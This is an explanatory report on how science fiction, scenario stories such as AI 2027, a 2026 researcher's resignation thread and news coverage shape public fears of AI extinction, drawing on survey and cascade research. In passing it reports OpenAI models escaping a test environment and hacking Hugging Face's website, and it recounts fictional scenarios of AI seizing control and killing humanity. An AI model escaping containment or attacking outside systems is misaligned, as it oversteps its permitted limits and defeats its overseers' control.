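Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up with science fiction, so they often use surveys. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Americans' attitudes to AI were related to how much science fiction they watched. Such a survey can only show a correlation, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about evil ones.

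Experiments have found weak effects. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and described the results on the politics site Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition. Asking people beforehand which science fiction films they had seen made no significant difference except among the keenest fans, who became more opposed. People who had watched many of these films were more opposed overall, but this is another correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the viewing.

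In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 1,936 American participants pictures of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a villain from the Marvel films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but a small one in combination with text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the villains next to a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". It was highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri next to a sentence about AI improving lives. But the study used only a few pictures in an online survey, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of watching films.

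In Appel, Krause and colleagues' *Meaning Through Fiction*, 56 students watched an entire film. Half saw *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his robot carer, and the rest saw a film without robots. The first group had a clearer idea afterwards of what such a robot could do for old people, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. But they were no more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea makes people feel closer to robots and therefore more willing to use them. However, the evidence for the later steps is only correlational. The robot was also friendly, and a film about a murderous one might have had a different effect.

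Direct warnings seem to change people's views more than fiction does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, and their views shifted substantially in one sitting. The comparison with the film studies isn't entirely fair, because these people read several pages of argument instead of seeing a few pictures. Another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which described AI as thinking or making decisions, but this human-like wording made little or no difference to their views.

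Fiction may influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half afterwards. Fifty brought up science fiction without being asked. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The worst future one student could imagine was "Like the Matrix!" The students' good futures were vaguer and more modest, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes.

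Yet only two of the 60 interviewees considered science fiction highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The students interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots. This was a small group from one city. They probably mentioned films so much more often than the British respondents because the interviewers had asked them to imagine a terrible future, whereas the British respondents were asked to define AI.

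### Treating a story as evidence

When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people replied with something like "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies". He explained what was wrong with this reply in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). People know the film is fiction, but they cite it as if it were a historical case in which building a very smart AI led to nuclear war. A scriptwriter decided what Skynet would do, so the film isn't evidence for or against a real machine doing the same.

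Yudkowsky admitted to treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone had cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much smarter. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

Official documents refer to fiction too. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that stop robots harming people in his stories. She calls the laws "a storytelling device".

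Stories also consistently mislead by favoring threats that people can fight. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Audiences want heroes with a chance of winning, so screenwriters give the machines armies that people might defeat. Writers also have to commit to details they can't know. Yudkowsky imagines a science fiction writer who admits this uncertainty by giving the hero a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

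### When detail makes a story convincing

Those details also lead people to judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break in relations would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because every future in which both things happen is also one in which relations end. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

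To see how this works with AI, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will permanently take control from humans. Suppose also that, if it does, there is a 20% chance that it will use biological weapons, and a 10% chance that an attack of that kind would come in 2030. The probability of the whole story is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002,

or one in 500. A vivid account of the 2030 attack may still frighten people more than the bare 10%, which is fifty times as likely.

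People who dismiss the danger can make the opposite mistake. Someone who finds the 2030 attack ridiculous has ruled out only 0.2 of the ten percentage points. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, for instance, makes fun of Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, calling it "very early science fiction" out of a poem from 1797, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The example does resemble the poem, but Bostrom used it to illustrate the general problem that a machine might pursue a harmless-sounding goal without limit. The poem's age has no bearing on whether that could happen.

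Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may take real concerns less seriously because those concerns sound like film plots. A few of their students had become more positive about AI in reaction to the gloom of the films. Yudkowsky thought that making everybody start by refuting *The Terminator* would be one of the most effective ways to corrupt the debate.

### Arguments told as stories

Some recent warnings deliberately combine argument with narrative. The most influential is probably Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a story, with dates, of how AI companies might reach superintelligence. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, an AI infects most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes this passage. Kokotajlo and colleagues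 called the scenario "one of many possible futures" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy.

In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Pearl (2026) reports with some alarm that the US vice-president, JD Vance, says he has read the scenario. Pearl, who once wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios himself, complains that AI people keep letting works of fiction "seep into their brains". He also mentions a Citrini Research scenario about white-collar unemployment that caused share prices to dip.

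Calling *AI 2027* fiction is only partly fair, because the AI Futures Project takes bets on its accuracy. According to the project's round-up of reactions, one critic, Jan Kulveit, will pay $800 if it proves as accurate as a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. Kokotajlo says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that the method meant they "had to make a bunch of stuff up", but that the 2021 scenario turned out closer to reality than he had expected. It also got some things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American restrictions on chip exports to China came in 2022, while the scenario had them in 2024. One fairly successful scenario is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works for superintelligence.

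The title also caused confusion. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year but would still have an 85% chance of being wrong. But a story needs a date, and readers remember it. According to Wennerberg, by November 2026 the project was predicting that an AI able to match an AI company's researchers would arrive sometime in 2027.

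In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) makes a better objection than Pearl's. Kaveh says that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computing but "two or three vague paragraphs" to how everybody dies. Comparisons with chess computers like Deep Blue don't persuade Kaveh, because in the real world even a superintelligence would have to move material around the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. The disagreement is about how far intelligence can get around physical obstacles. More detail about the attack would let critics check whether at least one route works, though it wouldn't make extinction more likely.

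In July 2026 the team published a happier sequel. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040, and recommends that they do so. The scenario is the sort of detailed good future that the students in Budapest found hard to imagine.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is mostly argument, but its middle part tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. Yudkowsky has warned people against treating fiction as evidence, and he can use Sable as an illustration without contradicting that warning. Readers may be less careful to distinguish illustration from evidence.

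Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, already around 50%, rose to about 70% after the event among the 89 people who answered both surveys. But respondents had to choose between wide bands, 61% chose the same band both times, and the mean rose by only six points. Newcomers moved most. Of the fifteen people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. The event also included 35 minutes of conversation with counterarguments, so the result provides very little evidence about the effect of Sable.

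Documentaries can make the danger vivid without a fictional machine. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), which Daniel Roher directed with Charlie Tyrell, Roher interviews people who build AI and people who fear it while he and his wife are expecting a child. The baby gives viewers a reason to care whether the predictions come true, though it isn't evidence that they will.

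## How one warning reaches millions when earlier ones did not

People had been warning about superintelligence in films, books and scenarios for decades before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Very little in his argument was new, and more senior people had already made it in public. Yet his post drew more views in a day than any earlier resignation from an AI company had drawn in total, so most of its reach must be due to something other than the argument.

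### The resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he posted a seven-message thread on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

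Journalists quoted the rest of the thread less often. In it, Coxon tried to explain why people who believe this keep building. In his view, many at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

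Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon gave no proof or specific examples and suggested no new legislation. She is right about the proof. The next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), but he worried that the race would force it to. The complaint about legislation is a little unfair, because a temporary ban would presumably need some.

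Reports conflict on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. Four months is probably right, since that figure comes from Coxon and fits the six-month vesting rule he described. Either way, he gave up his Anthropic shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI.

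Two researchers had recently left the same companies with similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg gives view counts for both. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) give later totals for Coxon.

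| Post | Views | When counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | no date given | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million | within 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Coxon, September 2026 | over 115 million | 9 September | Mills |
| Coxon | over 150 million | 10 September | Forlini |
| Coxon | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |
| Coxon | 173 million | 25 September | Johnston |

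The fairest comparison is with Sharma, because both counts come from roughly the first two days. Coxon had about 150 times as many views as Sharma and about 28 times as many as Leike. About two-thirds of the views Coxon had by 25 September came within a day of the post, and the last twelve days added only four million.

These figures are X's counts of views, not of people. X had about 125 million daily users on phones in January 2026, according to *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (Fischer and Mills, 2026). If every view on the first day had come from a different person on a phone, more than nine in ten of those users would have seen the post, which is hard to believe. But X presumably counted views the same way for all three researchers, so the ratios between them are still meaningful.

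### The first week

People outside the AI industry reacted within hours. Jon Favreau, who wrote speeches for Barack Obama, and Bill Ackman, an investor who supports Donald Trump, both replied with one word, "Concerning". Gilmour (2026) collected these and other replies in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*. They show that people could share the alarm and still want very different things. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called the thread another reason to pass his "AI Kill Switch Bill". Patrick Bet-David, a conservative podcaster, thought superintelligence seemed inevitable because no country would trust its enemies to stop.

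Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had expressed alarm and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable response to the earlier warnings. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI, noticed the change when an arts reporter in her group chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

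The heads of the companies mostly agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on, and set out his own position in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". paddo points out that Amodei still planned to keep building, and concludes that he and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development.

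Neither company had listed its shares, so there was no share price to show directly how investors judged it. Garfinkle wrote that Friday that both were on their way to listing, and that investors would eventually test the public's fears. By Monday she had added an update about Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026.

Opponents took slightly longer to organise. A Pentagon official dismissed the alarm within days, and by 25 September Trump had called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", as Johnston reported.

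### Four mechanisms

Social scientists had studied sudden alarms long before this one, and four of their ideas apply here. Each points to a different kind of evidence.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues asked why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while some serious ones cause very little. Their explanation starts with an event or a report of one. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on the news, each selecting some parts and adding an interpretation. Kasperson and colleagues called them "amplification stations", by analogy with radio. People respond by protesting, selling shares or demanding laws. These responses also become news, which the stations pass on to people who had no interest in the original event.

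The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a common example of amplification. It killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and years of opposition to nuclear power across the United States. The stations that relay a signal can also weaken it. Radon gas in houses, for example, causes many lung cancers, but most people rarely think about it.

The Coxon case fits this description well. A reader who ignored the thread could still have heard about it from a senator or Sheryl Crow. However, almost any alarm fits. Sharma had access to the same stations in February, and the framework does not predict which warnings they will amplify.

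The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a fear can spread through an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of it. When somebody voices a fear, others can think of it more easily, so it seems more plausible to them and some of them voice it too. Kuran and Sunstein argued that this continues because people who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming foolish or callous.

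The first pressure can mislead people even when they respond to it rationally. Suppose two people separately study whether AI is dangerous, and both announce that it is. A third person's own evidence points the other way, but it is one piece against two, so she reasonably agrees with them. A fourth person sees three people in agreement and joins them. Eventually a thousand people may have endorsed the claim based on two people's evidence. So it matters who agreed with Coxon. Someone who works inside Anthropic may have his own evidence, whereas a celebrity who reposts the thread is probably relying on Coxon's.

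In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran had already described a different process, in which public opinion changes without people changing their minds. It depends on what he called preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. If many people do this, each of them hears only the others' public statements and concludes that hardly anyone shares their view. Public opinion can look stable for years until a few people speak up, perhaps because they care most or have least to lose. This makes speaking up slightly safer for the next few, who make it safer still for others, and public opinion can reverse in days. Kuran's main example was the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised even many of the people who brought it about.

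Coxon was describing preference falsification when he wrote that senior people sound calm in the press and frightened in private. Johnston calls what followed "a major preference cascade". To tell a preference cascade from an availability cascade, a researcher would need to know what people privately thought before 8 September. The thread freed people to say they were afraid if they already were, and changed their beliefs if they were not.

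In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of other people who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

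Suppose the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, and everyone else stayed the same. The first person would still break a window, but the riot would end there because everyone else needs at least two others to join in first.

Let F(N) be the number of people whose threshold is N or lower. If N people are acting now, F(N) will act next, and the process stops when F(N) = N.

| People acting now (N) | F(N), original crowd | F(N), one person changed |
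| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, so it stops |
| 2 | 3 | not reached |
| 50 | 51 | not reached |
| 99 | 100 | not reached |

The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so a pollster would find practically the same opinions in both. Yet a reporter would describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker. Granovetter argued that nobody can reliably use a crowd's actions to infer what its members wanted.

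One more person can also set off a cascade that would otherwise fail. If an outsider joins the lone rioter in the second crowd, two people are acting, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join. That makes four, and the rest follow. So a prompt endorsement from one colleague could in principle turn a post that a few thousand people would share into one that reaches most of the country. In practice, nobody knows people's thresholds, and users of X don't all see the same crowd.

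### Why this warning and not the others

Coxon's rank can't explain why his warning reached millions when earlier ones did not. He had been at Anthropic for a few months, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had built his reputation over decades, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist when he resigned in 2024.

Coxon's wording probably helped. He said that AI could kill everyone by 2030, whereas Leike complained about one company's priorities, so Lichtenberg overstates the similarity in calling Leike's post "nearly identical". *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that fear sells because it is the simplest story. But Hinton had been giving odds on catastrophe since 2023, so frightening words alone don't explain why Coxon's warning reached millions.

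Coxon got fast and explicit support from people who still worked at the company, which Leike and Sharma apparently lacked. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) published a story about Hubinger's reply, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, online the next morning, European time. Two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". Readers could no longer dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee, and newspapers had a second source that included a number.

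The timing suggests that this support sped up a spread that had already begun. According to the posting times encoded in X's post ID numbers, Coxon started his thread at 5.04 p.m. in California, Favreau replied at 6.10, and Hubinger gave his estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction at 6.27. So the thread had reached at least one prominent person in politics before Hubinger posted. But most of the 115 million views came later, and the thread might still have faded without him.

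Agreement among insiders was not new in September. By Lichtenberg's count, more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter about pacing AI, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. (The Next Web counted about 1,400, perhaps because people went on signing.) The letter had far more insiders behind it than Coxon did and came just after a frightening incident, yet it drew much less attention. It also makes a strong version of the preference falsification story hard to accept, because so many employees had already put their names to their concern. But the signatories asked for tools and did not say that everyone might die. Coxon's colleagues may have felt free to share the milder worry in July, and the blunter one only after he had voiced it.

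In the incident behind the letter, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini thinks this gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lambert also cites OpenAI's mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as a sign of how capable the systems had become. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September. This explains well why Coxon's warning reached far more people than that of Sharma, who resigned before the Hugging Face attack, but less well why widespread alarm did not begin in July.

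Lichtenberg emphasises a different change in the audience. Data centres faced almost no political opposition when Leike resigned, but in the first quarter of 2026 local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, a Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict building. This opposition could explain why politicians of both parties found it safe to attack AI companies. It explains the thread's reach less well, since people who object to their electricity bills don't necessarily worry about extinction, and there is no evidence on whether they shared the thread.

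According to Lambert, Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. He also gave a round of interviews straight afterwards. Advance publicity gave the thread a better start, but Hinton had spoken to the New York Times when he left Google, so coverage in a major newspaper can't explain the whole difference. On the day Coxon resigned, Joe Rogan's podcast also released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Anyone who heard it would have found Coxon's claim familiar by the evening, which is how an availability cascade is supposed to work. It is not known whether listeners went on to share the thread.

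X's algorithm must have played a part, because it decides what users see. Systems that rank posts generally favour those already getting attention, so the algorithm would have multiplied the effect of other factors, though nobody outside X can say by how much. AI researchers, journalists and company executives also use X more or less as a group chat, as Fischer and Mills describe, so a post there can quickly reach the people who make AI news. Lichtenberg suggests that something as mundane as which accounts shared the thread first may have decided the outcome.

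The record therefore supports two explanations best. The events of 2026 had made the public more receptive than it was in 2024 or even in February, and Coxon's colleagues backed him quickly in unusually blunt terms. The exclusive, the podcast and the algorithm plausibly helped too. But they all arrived within about a day, and with only one case, no one can know how far the warning would have spread without Rogan or Hubinger. If Granovetter's model is roughly right, the difference between 1 million views and 173 million may not have had a large cause. Other resignations in the same climate would be the best test. If someone equally blunt, with equally vocal colleagues, reached only a few million people, luck would look more important.

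### Was it an organised campaign?

Critics soon said that AI safety groups had planned the whole episode. The most detailed version of this claim comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI and who disagrees with the extinction warnings. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere and that his technical record is real. He objects that the press presented Coxon as a programmer who became frightened by his own work, when Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on a leading language model. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of them regard AI as the greatest danger to humanity.

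Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London institution for people who want to change politics with technology. It has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics say it was worth $20,159, but Goertzel calls that figure "online gossip" because the detailed records no longer seem to be public. He also mentions 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that has advised young people to join AI companies and change them from within.

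If Coxon expected disaster before he joined OpenAI, his testimony deserves less weight as a report of what he found there. But that expectation would not be evidence that anybody planned the resignation with him. Coxon also did not say in the thread that he had started out unconcerned. Goertzel writes that Coxon "probably" timed his exit for maximum effect, but he offers no documents to support this.

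The best-documented coordination is the Wall Street Journal exclusive. Lambert, who thinks the chance of human extinction from AI is too low to be worth discussing, calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the idea of a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told campaigners about the thread in group chats beforehand and asked them to spread it, and that some politicians may have known, but he calls this normal practice. He thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected it to spread so far.

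A more specific allegation appeared on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted it on the forum Free Republic from the X account of Pirate Wires, a technology publication. Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. If the report is true, his denial was misleading at best. But Coxon's post had just drawn 100 million views, so he had good reason to accept help with media requests even if nothing was planned beforehand. A further claim, that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement, would show planning if true, but it rests on one unnamed source.

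People who oppose regulation were coordinating too. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, such as calling them a cult or tying them to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups it funds. Johnston works for an organisation that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. He found the accounts by searching for people making these arguments, so his figures don't measure the industry's share of all criticism. He acknowledges that some of the loudest critics had no known connection to the industry. Attacks would also be expected to spike after a famous event if critics were simply reacting to the news.

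There is stronger evidence of payment on that side, though not specifically about Coxon. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by the same organisation, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of payment, but one influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

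Kuran and Sunstein expected most cascades to involve "availability entrepreneurs", activists who understand how alarm spreads and deliberately try to start or stop it. Such activists are always working on hundreds of issues, and nearly all of their efforts fail. If Coxon had a publicist and a friendly newspaper, then his thread was more like other campaigns, most of which never reach 173 million views.

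## What newsrooms select and why

People who don't use X heard about Jacob Coxon's thread from a journalist, a politician or a friend. Researchers who counted articles from 2022 to 2024 found that extinction made up a small part of AI coverage, though anyone who followed the news the week of the thread could have concluded that the coverage is mostly about extinction.

### What AI coverage consists of

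*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers started with 1.2 million links to articles that mentioned at least one of 41 AI terms. They dropped company blogs and outlets without a usable political rating, and lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links. That left 42,853 articles from national outlets in 27 countries.

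GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found 16,312 articles that described some harm from AI and summarised each harm separately. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand to settle the categories, and the model sorted the rest. The table shows the six categories the model handled best. An article can count in several rows.

| Category | Examples | % of articles about harm | % of all AI articles |
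| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societal | job losses, election deception | 50.6 | 19.3 |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9 | 12.5 |
| Cognitive | over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Content safety | child abuse images, hate speech | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Environmental | carbon emissions, water use | 1.9 | 0.7 |

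Extinction or loss of control came up in about one in 14 articles on harm and about one in 36 articles on AI.

These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are correct, was only 0.60 out of 1 across all the categories. Allaham and colleagues kept the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases, but in a few of these only 60–65% of its picks were correct. Missed cases and wrong picks partly cancel out in the totals. If the model finds 70% of the cases and 65% of its picks are correct, the total is only about 8% too high. A true share of 6% or 9% for existential risk is therefore plausible, but 30% would be surprising.

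Societal harms were mentioned most often in every region, followed by legal harms. Existential risk featured most in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least in Africa, with North America at 6.7%. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). In Oceania, existential risk appeared in 23.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about harm, but the sample contained very few right-wing outlets from that region.

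*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked at 12,385 articles from six countries about AI harms over the same period. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It agreed with the human coders much better, with an F1 score of 0.90 on a test of 300 harms. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of the four most common kinds of harm for which full figures are available.

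| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

Extinction has no category of its own here and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which came up in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. That category also includes unreliable chatbots, so the share of articles that mention extinction must be smaller.

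Left-wing and right-wing American outlets ran different stories within the same categories. On system safety, left-wing outlets wrote about AI's weaknesses, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about machines powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Discrimination came up in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and police who wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman because of a facial recognition error. Allaham and colleagues gave these as examples and did not count how often each kind of story appeared.

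The two studies share their authors, a news database, a period and a language model, so they don't confirm each other independently.

In December 2018, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported on eight months of articles from six UK outlets. Nearly 60% were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. The study counted topics and sources, while Allaham and colleagues counted harms, so comparing the two can't show whether the press moved from products to harms after 2018.

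Article counts also give a passing mention in a business story the same weight as *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, which read "The End of Humanity". The later studies combine 34 months of coverage, starting well before ChatGPT came out. If extinction stories were concentrated in the spring of 2023, their share in those months could have been several times higher than 7%. No similar study covers September 2026.

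### Why bad news gets clicks

*Manufacturing Pessimism* summarises research showing that editors have long favoured events that are negative, large and unexpected. Human extinction would be as negative and as large as an event can be, and a warning about it from someone who was building AI is also unexpected.

Editors can measure what attracts readers online. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on the records of 22,743 experiments by Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. The archive contains about 105,000 headlines, but many experiments varied only the picture, so the main analysis used 53,699 headlines from 12,448 experiments.

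In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 people. That gain is small, but it requires only a change of wording. Other differences in wording could matter far more. Two headlines for one story about a child and some cartoons both contained a negative word, but one had a click rate of 1.10% and the other 0.66%.

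Robertson and colleagues predicted that frightening words would increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The experiments therefore support the old newsroom belief that bad news sells, but not the more specific idea that fear does.

Fear may still help a story spread, because people share articles for different reasons than they read them. Sharing is public, and people may do it to warn friends or show which side they are on. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that this gives journalists a further incentive to write negative articles, since many people get their news from links that others post.

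The Upworthy experiments can't show which stories editors should choose, because all the headlines in a test belonged to the same story. The evidence on story choice is anecdotal. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, collected some examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In 2023 the Guardian journalist Steve Rose said that an article on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. An essay in the Financial Times about the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website that day.

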